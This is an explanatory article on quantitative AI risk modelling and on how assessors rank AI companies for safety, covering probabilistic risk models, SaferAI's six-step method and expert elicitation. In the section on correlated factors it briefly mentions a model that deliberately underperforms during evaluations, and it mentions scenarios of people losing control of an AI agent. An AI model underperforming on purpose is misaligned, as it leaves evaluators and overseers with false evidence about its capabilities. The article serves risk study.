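# Quantifying AI Risk and Ranking AI Companies on Safety

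## What a risk estimate and a safety score each measure

Arguments about the danger of artificial intelligence increasingly rely on two kinds of number. A risk estimate is the probability that harm of a given size will occur within a given period, reported with its uncertainty. An example is a 5% chance that criminals using AI will do more than $10 billion of damage next year. A safety score is a grade or percentage that outside assessors give an AI developer for its safety practices. Assessors create a company ranking by sorting several developers by score.

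Risk estimates for AI and safety scores for AI companies are both recent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) described quantitative risk modelling of AI as still in its infancy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking by the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, goes back only to November 2024. The methods and vocabulary behind the risk estimates are much older and come from nuclear engineering and insurance.

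### Risk as a list of outcomes

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which AI risk modellers still cite, distinguishes risk from hazard, two terms that everyday speech treats as the same. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source will cause actual loss. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, but crossing it on a liner carries a small one because the ship is a safeguard.

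On their account, an analyst states a risk by answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. Safety engineers shorten this to the likelihood of harmful events combined with the severity of their outcomes, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to events that AI causes or worsens. The probability also needs a period. A 10% chance of disaster per year is a much greater risk than a 10% chance per century, so engineers usually state probabilities per unit of time, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains.

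The invented table below lists everything that misuse of some AI system might cost in one year. Exactly one row comes true.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability | Probability × loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notable harm | $0 | 89% | $0 | 100% |
| Minor | $10 million | 8% | $0.8 million | 11% |
| Serious | $200 million | 2.5% | $5 million | 3% |
| Major | $4 billion | 0.45% | $18 million | 0.5% |
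| Extreme | $100 billion | 0.05% | $50 million | 0.05% |

**Expected annual loss** is the average harm per year, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In the table, it is the sum of the fourth column, $73.8 million. *Expected Annual Loss*, a page from the US disaster agency FEMA, applies the measure to floods, storms and other natural hazards. Nothing notable happens in 89 years out of 100, and no outcome in the table costs close to $73.8 million, so the figure does not describe a typical year. About two thirds of the total comes from the last row, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000.

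**Exceedance probability** is the chance that harm in a period is greater than a stated amount. For $1 billion it is 0.45% plus 0.05%, or 0.5% a year. The rows can be added because they are mutually exclusive. Insurers often express this probability as a return period, which is one divided by the exceedance probability, here 200 years. When several independent events can happen in the same year, the analyst multiplies together the chances that each does *not* happen and subtracts the product from one. This formula appears in *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society. It also converts a yearly probability into one for a longer period. A 0.5% chance per year comes to about 4.9% over ten years if the years are independent and the danger stays constant, though few people would assume that the danger from AI will stay constant.

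The **worst case** ignores likelihood. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines it as the physically possible scenario with the most severe consequences, and distinguishes it from the worst *credible* case, the most severe scenario that a reasonable person would find plausible. The $100 billion row is at most a worst credible case, since it is only the worst outcome that someone thought to include in the table. The strict definition does little to help people choose between advanced AI systems. Some researchers consider human extinction possible, and anyone who agrees will list it as the worst case for every sufficiently capable model.

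Expected annual loss is the most convenient of these measures, but it leaves out the most information. A system that costs society exactly $73.8 million every year has the same expected annual loss as the one in the table, but no chance of a billion-dollar year. Kaplan and Garrick call the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates rare catastrophes with frequent nuisances. They treat the whole curve of exceedance probabilities, from small losses to large, as the risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues more narrowly that the average is useful to a decision maker who cares about average losses, but insufficient for one who is averse to risk and gives the extremes more weight. Modellers of AI risk have mostly accepted this point. Murray and colleagues, for example, want their method to support claims of the form "an X% probability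 of more than $Y in annual damage", which is one point on such a curve.

### Chance and ignorance

In a real estimate, some of the probabilities in the table would be more reliable than others, because two different kinds of uncertainty go into them. The table does not show this difference.

Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a one-in-six probability, but nobody can predict which will come up. This is aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance. If the die may be loaded, the thrower does not know the probabilities themselves. This is epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. According to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), more information reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. For example, a thousand throws will show that a die is loaded, but they will not help anyone predict the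 next throw of a fair one.

Uncertainty about one row can outweigh all the other rows in an estimate. Suppose the 0.05% probability in the extreme row could be anything from 0.005% to 0.5%. That row then contributes between $5 million and $500 million to the expected annual loss, while the others together contribute about $24 million. The total could be anywhere from about $29 million to $524 million.

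It is more honest to report an uncertain risk estimate as a range than as a single number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who is unsure how often a model produces inaccurate information and can put the chance between 25% and 50% instead of at 40%. Kaplan and Garrick go further and replace the single risk curve with a family of curves, so that an analyst can claim, for instance, 90% confidence that losses above some level occur no more often than a certain frequency. An analyst can always average the range into one number, and someone who has to decide today may need to, but the width of the range is relevant to whether to gather more evidence first.

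Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" for a degree of confidence, so it can apply to an event that has never happened. They reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials. They set the scale for probability with a lottery. On that scale, a person who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.5% is about as confident of it as of drawing one of five marked coupons from a basket of a thousand. Under this definition, a lack of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, but the number describes what somebody knows, and a better-informed person may reasonably give a different one.

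For AI, ignorance is the larger part. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons:

- There is little historical record of harm.
- Outside researchers often lack access to the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.
- Developers do not assemble a model from parts whose function they understand. They fit billions of numbers to data, and have no blueprint from which to predict what the result will do.
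- Tests in a laboratory are weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, among real users and other AI systems.

In 1992, Hurricane Andrew cost insurers far more than they had expected from past losses. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), the industry then turned quickly to models that simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of possible storms. Those models draw on the science of wind and water, but nobody has an equivalent science of what a new AI model will do or what people will do with it.

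In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify the ways a system may fail and put bounds on them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, borrows the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. In such situations, analyzing the listed scenarios more carefully will not make the list complete.

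Kaplan and Garrick met this objection from critics of reactor safety studies and answered it by adding a row labelled "other". The analyst estimates its probability from the evidence that no unlisted scenario has happened yet. This works tolerably for reactors, which run for decades with much the same design, but less well for AI, because developers replace their models within months and most of the years without such an event involved weaker systems. An "other" row is still better than none, since the analyst has to estimate the probability of what the list leaves out, but for AI that estimate will be mostly judgement.

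### Developers, safety frameworks and benchmarks

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are as capable, or nearly as capable, as any that exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but the group has no clear boundary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies and the Future of Life Institute assesses nine, and only five appear on both lists.

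A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The company typically names dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and commits to certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached those capabilities. Safety frameworks generally do not contain a risk estimate. As Murray and colleagues point out, the thresholds concern what a model can do, not how much harm is likely to follow. The companies also do not define with any precision how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25% on this item in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

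Evidence that a model has reached a threshold comes partly from *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that testers can compare models. Cybench, for example, consists of cybersecurity problems. A high score is evidence of a hazard, but the amount of damage also depends on how many attackers use the model, whom they target and how well the targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues therefore use capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output, and Murray and colleagues use benchmarks the same way in their six-step method.

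### From indicators to one score

Assessors who rank companies judge each one on a set of indicators, such as whether it lets outsiders test its models before release or whether it protects employees who report problems. They group related indicators into domains, then combine the results into a single composite score, usually a weighted average.

A company's composite safety score depends on how its components are weighted. If one company earns 80 out of 100 for disclosure and 20 for testing, and another earns 40 and 60, they tie at 50 with equal weights. If testing counts double, the first falls to 40 and the second rises to 53. No measurement can settle which weighting is right, because the choice is a judgement about what good practice consists of. A composite score also loses detail, as an expected annual loss does, so a company with one glaring weakness can score the same as a company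 that is mediocre throughout.

Assessors base their safety scores mostly on documents. Stelling and colleagues score only the frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria, and acknowledge that this may underrate a company with strong but poorly documented internal practices and overrate one that makes good promises but follows through poorly. The *AI Safety Index*, in which seven reviewers grade companies with the help of 37 indicators, draws on a wider range of evidence, including benchmark results and a company survey. Its grades still rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of the Index's indicators concern current harms, but neither assessment estimates how much harm a company's models will cause.

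A risk estimate measures outcomes in the world, while a safety ranking measures a company's practices, and neither can be inferred from the other. The developer with the best safety practices may also build the most capable model and sell it to the most people, and so account for more risk than a careless rival whose model can do little. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a ranking mainly measures safeguards and leaves out much of the hazard. Likewise, a low estimate of harm from a model may reflect good safeguards, or only that the model is weak or that few criminals have tried it. Many estimates cover the damage that attackers do with whatever AI they can get, rather than the harm from a single company's models.

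Risk estimates and safety scores also use different units. In the latest Index, Anthropic scored 2.66 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale of school grades. The difference does not imply that Anthropic is a third safer, or correspond to any particular number of dollars or lives. Better practice probably does lower risk, other things equal, but that claim needs its own evidence. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between typical and leading frameworks could improve safety substantially, on the assumption that better frameworks go along with lower risk.

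Developers can use risk estimates to decide whether to release a model and where a safeguard would help most, and they can use assessments of their frameworks to find gaps. Regulators can compare an estimate with a limit, or check a framework against legal requirements. Insurers already use expected annual losses and exceedance curves to price hurricane and flood cover, and would want the same for AI. Investors look for exposure to AI-related losses. Journalists mostly use the rankings, to report which companies lead, which trail and how the scores are changing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the Index to business customers for judging how a vendor governs itself, but warns that its scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

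## Building a probabilistic model of harm from AI

A probabilistic risk model splits a harm into events and quantities small enough to estimate one at a time, then combines the estimates. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study applied this approach to nuclear accidents, its first large-scale use for a complex machine. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, published a six-step method that adapts the approach to AI. They developed it on cybercrime, where losses are comparatively easy to count.

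As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to extort money from small companies. An attempt succeeds only if the group gets into the company's network (probability 0.5), spreads to the critical machines (0.4) and locks the data before anyone stops it (0.5). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. A successful attack does $2 million of damage.

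100 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $2 million = $200 million a year

This is the baseline risk, with no or negligible use of AI. Now suppose AI brings in 20 more groups, lets each group make 15 attempts, and raises the chances of the first two steps to 0.6 and 0.5.

120 × 15 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $2 million = $540 million a year

The uplift of 2.7 times comes from 1.8 times as many attempts and a success rate 1.5 times as high. A safeguard that kept each group to 10 attempts would reduce the damage to $360 million, while one that removed AI's help with spreading through networks would reduce it only to $432 million. Such comparisons are a major reason to build a model instead of asking someone to estimate the total.

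### The six steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Lists of attackers, targets and methods; records of past attacks | A small set of representative scenarios |
| 2. Break each into risk factors | One scenario and specialists' knowledge of how it would unfold | A model with a blank for every factor |
| 3. Quantify the baseline | Historical frequencies, incident reports, case studies | A value for every factor without AI |
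| 4. Pick key risk indicators | Benchmarks and other evidence about AI systems | An indicator matched to each factor |
| 5. Estimate uplift | The indicators, the baseline and expert judgement | Values for the factors at several levels of AI capability |
| 6. Aggregate | All the estimates, with their ranges | A probability distribution for annual harm |

To choose scenarios, Murray and colleagues combine published lists of attackers (from hobbyists to the most capable states), targets and attack methods into 560 possibilities. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past. They also look for scenarios in which AI could supply a missing skill, multiply the number of attacks or make a new kind of attack possible. The domain also determines the unit of harm, which is dollars for cybercrime.

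Every model has the same three main parts: how often attempts begin, how likely each is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Murray and colleagues split the first part into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new attackers without leading existing ones to attack more often, or the reverse. They divide the chance of success into steps small enough for a specialist to estimate. Smaller steps are also easier to match with a benchmark, but each division commits the modeller to particular routes of attack and leaves out what the specialist knows about other routes. Where there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out, they leave the step undivided.

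They also leave out any step that fails for the same reason as an earlier one. Suppose someone adds "avoid detection" to the invented case as a fourth step, with a probability of 0.5, although the probability of locking the data already accounts for detection. This counts the same obstacle twice and lowers the baseline to $100 million.

To estimate the baseline, the modellers use historical records and have a specialist review every scenario. As a test, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer would catch a bad error, but it comes from only one reviewer and does not show that the other nine values were right. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline because they cannot happen without AI.

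The fourth and fifth steps connect the model to real AI systems. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as indicators because testers can run them cheaply on any new system. They ask experts to estimate each factor at about five levels of benchmark performance, so analysts can then use a system's score to find the value of each factor. Steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI keep their baseline values because AI has little room to raise them.

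### Trees, bow-ties, networks and simulation

Modellers have several standard ways to lay out a scenario. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. The probabilities in this fault tree and the other diagrams are invented.

```
A company loses its data
└─ AND
   ├─ Attackers get into the network
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ An employee falls for a phishing email (0.3)
   │     └─ The attackers exploit a software flaw (0.2)
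   └─ The company has no usable backup (0.5)
```

Every event under an AND gate has to happen for the harm to occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Under an OR gate, any one event is enough. If the two ways in are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the attackers get in with probability 0.44 and the company loses its data with probability 0.22. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for alternatives that rule each other out, such as stealing files over the network or through an insider with a USB stick. If the attackers had to choose one way into this network, their chance of getting in would be 0.2 or 0.3 instead of 0.44. Touzet and colleagues note that a fault tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. This tree has two, and both include the missing backup, so a working backup protects the company whichever way the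 attackers get in.

An event tree runs forwards from one initial event. This one simplifies an example from Touzet and colleagues.

```
A developer releases a model that can design phishing schemes
├─ Criminals do not adapt it (0.8) → no harm
└─ Criminals adapt it (0.2)
   ├─ Defences detect the attacks (0.9) → minor disruption
   └─ Defences miss the attacks (0.1)
      ├─ The power grid holds (0.95) → losses at some companies
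      └─ The power grid fails (0.05) → widespread blackout
```

Multiplying along the lowest branch gives the blackout a probability of 0.001. The probabilities of the four endings add up to 1, and together the endings form the kind of outcome list that Kaplan and Garrick call a risk. Engineers often use a fault tree to work out the probability at a branch of the event tree, such as the chance that the defences miss an attack.

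A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree at one critical event and marks the safeguards on both sides. A full diagram has many lines fanning out to the left and right. One of them might read:

```
phishing email → [email filter] → CRIMINALS IN THE NETWORK → [backups] → lost data
```

Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram centered on people losing control of an AI agent. Testing and limits on computing power are to the left of the event, and a coordinated international shutdown plan is to the right. The layout makes it easy to notice when all the safeguards are on one side.

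Trees are poorly suited to representing a cause that affects several branches at once. A Bayesian network can represent such a cause because one event can point to any number of others.

```
attacker's skill → gets into the network
attacker's skill → evades detection
gets into the network + evades detection → damage
```

Suppose an attack has two steps, breaking into a computer network and evading detection. Half of all attackers are skilled and complete each step with probability 0.9, while the rest do so with probability 0.1. Each step then succeeds half the time, and an analyst who multiplied 0.5 by 0.5 would conclude that a quarter of attacks succeed. The right answer is 41%, because the attackers who complete the first step are mostly skilled. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence, and it also lets the analyst update the probabilities on new evidence. If the analyst learns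 that an attacker has broken in, but not whether anyone has noticed, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of evading detection rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network as the overall structure of their model and include parts of fault and event trees within it. The drawback is that the analyst needs a probability for every combination of an event's causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 probabilities.

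The remaining tool, Monte Carlo simulation, deals with uncertain inputs. A computer draws a value for every factor from the range the experts gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times.

```
Draw 1:   95 groups × 12 attempts × 0.11 × $1.6 million =   $201 million
Draw 2:  130 groups × 14 attempts × 0.16 × $2.1 million =   $612 million
Draw 3:  170 groups × 22 attempts × 0.19 × $2.8 million = $1,990 million
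... and so on; then sort the results
```

The shape of each range affects the expected loss. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If each group could make anywhere from 5 to 55 attempts, and 15 is most likely, the mean is 20. The expected annual loss with AI is then $720 million, compared with $540 million if the most likely values are multiplied instead.

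Their simulation also leaves out good or bad luck in a particular year. Each draw is a guess at the true values of the factors, and the model calculates the average annual damage for those values. With 1,800 attempts a year this hardly matters, because luck mostly evens out. But suppose everyone agrees that one attack on the power grid has a 1% chance of succeeding each year and would cost $10 billion. Every draw then gives an average of $100 million, so no draw exceeds $1 billion, although the real chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1%. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would add luck, but they left it out to keep the model simple, and they advise modelling extreme losses separately. Without that addition, a claim from such a model that damage has an X% chance of exceeding $Y refers to average annual damage.

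### A broader and coarser alternative

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that engineers cannot use the failure rates of a modern AI system's parts to calculate how often the whole system will fail, as they do for a power system. The AI may also fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

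Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system, whereas Murray and colleagues begin with an attacker, a target and a method. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances, meaning the tools and access it has where people use it. For each one, they ask what could go wrong if it were as great as possible and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from the system's competence as well as from its mistakes. They also trace paths from the system to society, and from a harm back to the features that would make it possible. The framework's website, PRA for AI, provides a spreadsheet that takes assessors through the process and combines the results.

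The framework therefore covers a wider range of harms, including those that spread gradually through institutions, whereas Murray and colleagues make no claim for their method on diffuse effects such as disruption of the job market. Its estimates are much coarser, however. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, most of them wide, and a table converts the pair into one of ten risk levels. To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows if they do. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the result is 1 in 1,000, and the assessor records only the band that contains it. Because the second term is the chance of misuse, the formula would need a different second term for accidents.

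Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that such a systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Using broad bands also loses detail. If one band runs from $100 million to $1 billion, the invented case falls into it both with and without AI, which hides an uplift of 2.7 times and makes the bands too coarse for judging a safeguard. They may still reflect the evidence more honestly where experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten. The two methods work reasonably well together, since the broad search can identify the scenarios that deserve a detailed model.

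### Factors that move together

Multiplying the means of several factors gives the mean of their product only if the factors vary independently. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so each has a mean of 1. If they are independent, their product has a 25% chance of being 0.25, a 50% chance of being 0.75 and a 25% chance of being 2.25, so its mean is 1. If they are always high together or low together, the product is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2.25, and its mean is 1.25.

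These can serve as multipliers on the number of groups and the attempts per group in the invented case with AI. If the two multipliers are independent, the expected annual loss stays at $540 million, with a 25% chance of a loss above $1 billion. If they move together, the expected loss rises to $675 million and the chance of more than $1 billion doubles to 50%. A mistake about dependence therefore affects an estimate of the extremes more than an estimate of the average. Assuming independence can also overstate the damage. If AI mainly attracts amateurs, for example, the number of attackers will be high when their success rate is low.

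The same arithmetic applies to differences between real attackers. Suppose that 50 groups make 5 attempts each and succeed 5% of the time, while another 50 make 15 attempts each and succeed 15% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 125. Multiplying the 100 groups by their average number of attempts (10) and their average success rate (10%) gives only 100, because it ignores that the groups that make more attempts also succeed more often.

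For AI, there are good reasons to expect the factors to be correlated. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at evading detection. Errors in testing can also correlate the factors. If evaluators fail to draw out everything a model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms, all the factors that depend on the test results will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability of such errors, that probability would have more influence than any other parameter.

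Their method deals with part of the problem. Each step's probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded, so the order of events within an attack causes no error. Each draw in the simulation also takes all its values from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. But they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

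Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 22 experts, say that most current models assume that factors are independent and that this is rarely justified. Dependence is hard to model because there are so many relationships. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. A statistical function called a copula can impose any chosen degree of dependence on a pair, but someone has to choose the degree, usually with hardly any data. A poor guess may add more error than it removes. Jackson and colleagues take this as a practical argument for small models.

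### Missing scenarios and double counting

Paté-Cornell says a quantitative risk analysis rests on a complete set of known failure scenarios, or at least of classes of scenario. No model of AI risk comes close to having one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past and could miss, for example, an AI agent that uses an AI worm to attack self-driving cars. They think this is tolerable for a 12-month forecast because new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. That judgement will need regular review because AI is improving quickly.

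A scenario can also leave out routes to an event. Modellers usually add a "leak" to each gate, a small probability that the event happens in some way they did not list. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. A leak of 0.05 would raise the probability at the OR gate in the fault tree above only from 0.44 to about 0.47. But if the listed routes had a combined probability of only 0.001, the same leak would account for nearly all the risk. Leaving it out therefore distorts estimates most for events that look very unlikely.

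For these reasons, Murray and colleagues do not offer a figure for total risk. The workshop paper goes further and suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can help compare safeguards or find the most dangerous routes, but it cannot show that a system is safe. These results are also lower bounds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high.

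Adding the damage from separate scenarios can overstate the total if the scenarios overlap. For example, one extortion scenario might begin with phishing and another with a software flaw, each with 100 groups and $200 million of damage. If 30 groups appear in both, and each has time for only 10 attempts a year across the two, there are 170 groups rather than 200, and the total is $340 million rather than $400 million. The same incident can also be counted twice, once as data theft and once as extortion.

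Overlap between routes within a single model needs similar care. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which has a probability of 0.5, and each then needs a separate step that also has a probability of 0.5. Each route succeeds a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 0.44 probability that at least one succeeds. But both routes fail if the shared step fails. The correct figure is the 0.5 probability of the shared step times the 0.75 probability that at least one of the separate steps succeeds, or about 0.38. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating shared steps once, before combining the routes.

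### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Most current models describe one likely attack against a fixed set of defences, but real attackers learn, even within a single campaign. Touzet and colleagues give the example of criminals who use the failures of their first 100 phishing attempts to design the next one. An analyst who gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the probability that one eventually succeeds.

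A static model also leaves out how criminals and victims respond to successful attacks. In the invented case, the average attempt does $200,000 of damage without AI and $300,000 with it. If the criminals' takings rise in proportion, extortion becomes more profitable, and many more than 20 new groups may join. Victims will also respond. If companies improved their defences enough to cut the chance of an attack spreading through a network from 0.5 to 0.3, annual damage with AI would fall from $540 million to $324 million. These responses have opposite effects on damage, so the model's estimate could be too high or too low.

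Modellers could give each month its own factors, or write rules for how defenders react to losses. They could also simulate a population of attackers and defenders who respond to one another. Jackson and colleagues consider such additions feasible, but each adds more numbers to estimate. The alternative is to keep the models static and revise them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to do that.

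A Bayesian network cannot by itself model feedback between attack and defence, because its arrows cannot form a loop. It can show an attack leading to a better defence, but not that defence affecting the same attack in turn. This limits the main rival to the SaferAI method, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes one or more large networks to judge whether the danger from AI has crossed a set threshold. Its networks would include defensive measures as separate causes, so an analyst could compare weak defences with strong ones but could not follow an arms race between attackers and defenders.

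### Disagreement about structure

Workshop participants did not agree on which model structure suits which AI risk. Two teams could model the same attack, one with a fault tree and the other with a Bayesian network, and have trouble comparing the results. In cybersecurity, different teams can at least build the steps in their models from a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK. Nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Participants also doubted that adding detail to a model is worthwhile while data are so poor, since it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

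Murray and Wisakanto both co-wrote the workshop paper, so it is not an outside review of their methods, but its criticisms are still substantial. Jackson and colleagues mainly suggest using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do, instead of looking for one best model. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to make a decision. This agreement is weaker evidence, however, if both models use numbers from the same few experts and benchmarks.

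A more basic objection to this kind of model is that experts could estimate the annual damage directly. Someone who knows the criminal market may allow for new entrants, better defences and routes the model doesn't list without writing them down. Murray and colleagues partly agree. They say experts can often estimate a high-level outcome from implicit knowledge, and that answers to very narrow questions may not form a coherent scenario if each expert imagined a different mechanism.

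They reply that explicit numbers for each part show where experts disagree, and which disagreements affect the result most. Two experts might both put the damage with AI at $540 million and seem to agree, but one may believe that 120 groups succeed in 15% of their attempts, and the other that 60 groups succeed in 30%. Investigators can then try to settle the difference by counting the groups. This is a good argument for breaking the estimate into parts, but it doesn't show that the modellers chose the right parts. An expert who accepts every number in the model may still reject the total because the model leaves out something important. It would be worth also asking each expert to estimate the total directly, since a large gap between that estimate and the model's result would suggest that one of the two leaves something out.

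## Where the probabilities come from

A risk model needs a value for every factor, but there are few records to draw on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's six-step method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and even the baseline values were hard to estimate. Criminals reveal little about their operations, and what they do reveal is mostly about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice. There are few figures on how often a particular step of an attack fails.

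The effect of AI on each factor is harder to find in records, and the problem may get worse. Jackson and colleagues expect that once attackers routinely use AI, researchers will no longer know what attacks without it look like. Measuring uplift may then require experiments in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Such studies are still uncommon, so modellers get most of their numbers for uplift from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject.

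### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025.

SaferAI uses a variant called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), with fewer people and much narrower questions. The experts discuss the questions to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. The organisers then mathematically combine any estimates that still differ.

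SaferAI has used human experts to estimate uplift for only one of its nine cyber models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In such an attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each expert worked alone and gave four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. An answer might be 20%, 45%, 30% and 80% confidence. The experts also wrote down their reasons.
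2. The group met online to discuss the differences. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion.
3. The experts went away and revised their numbers alone.
4. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each revised answer and combined the curves.

The curve depends on the stated confidence as well as the bounds. If a second expert gave the same bounds with only 50% confidence, half the area under that expert's curve would lie outside them. The IDEA protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level because this seems to make them less overconfident than asking everyone for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%.

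The procedure takes a lot of work. The ransomware model has ten factors, and the researchers wanted each one estimated at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 sets of numbers per expert in each round. Murray and colleagues say one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

The quality of the experts' answers varied. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range, so the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. It was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that some experts' ranges are poor guides to their uncertainty, though it does not show who was right, since an outlier may know something the others do not. One expert's value with AI was a third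 of the baseline, apparently given without taking the baseline into account. Another expert gave the same value at all five levels of capability.

Experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

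SaferAI has not yet compared these results with experts' direct estimates of total damage because it lacked the time and money. In comments on its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* on the forum LessWrong, it cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which narrow questions gave better results, but acknowledged that errors in combining the answers might cancel the gain.

### Combining the answers

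Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 1%, 5% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 12%. Another common rule converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back:

(1/99 × 5/95 × 30/70)^(1/3) ≈ 0.061, and 0.061 / 1.061 ≈ 5.8%

The median, which forecasting studies often report, is 5%. The same three opinions therefore support a headline figure of 5%, 5.8% or 12%.

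The rules are sensitive to different experts' answers. If the most worried expert moves from 30% to 60%, the arithmetic mean rises from 12% to 22%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 5.8% to 8.5%. If the least worried expert moves from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 11.7%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.3%. If an expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds becomes zero, whatever the others believe. The median stays at 5% in all these cases.

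There is a good argument for each mean. If exactly one of the experts has the right picture of the world, and a decision maker considers each equally likely to be that one, the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If the experts learn something that doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, so the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 19.2% if they update first and 21.4% if they pool first.

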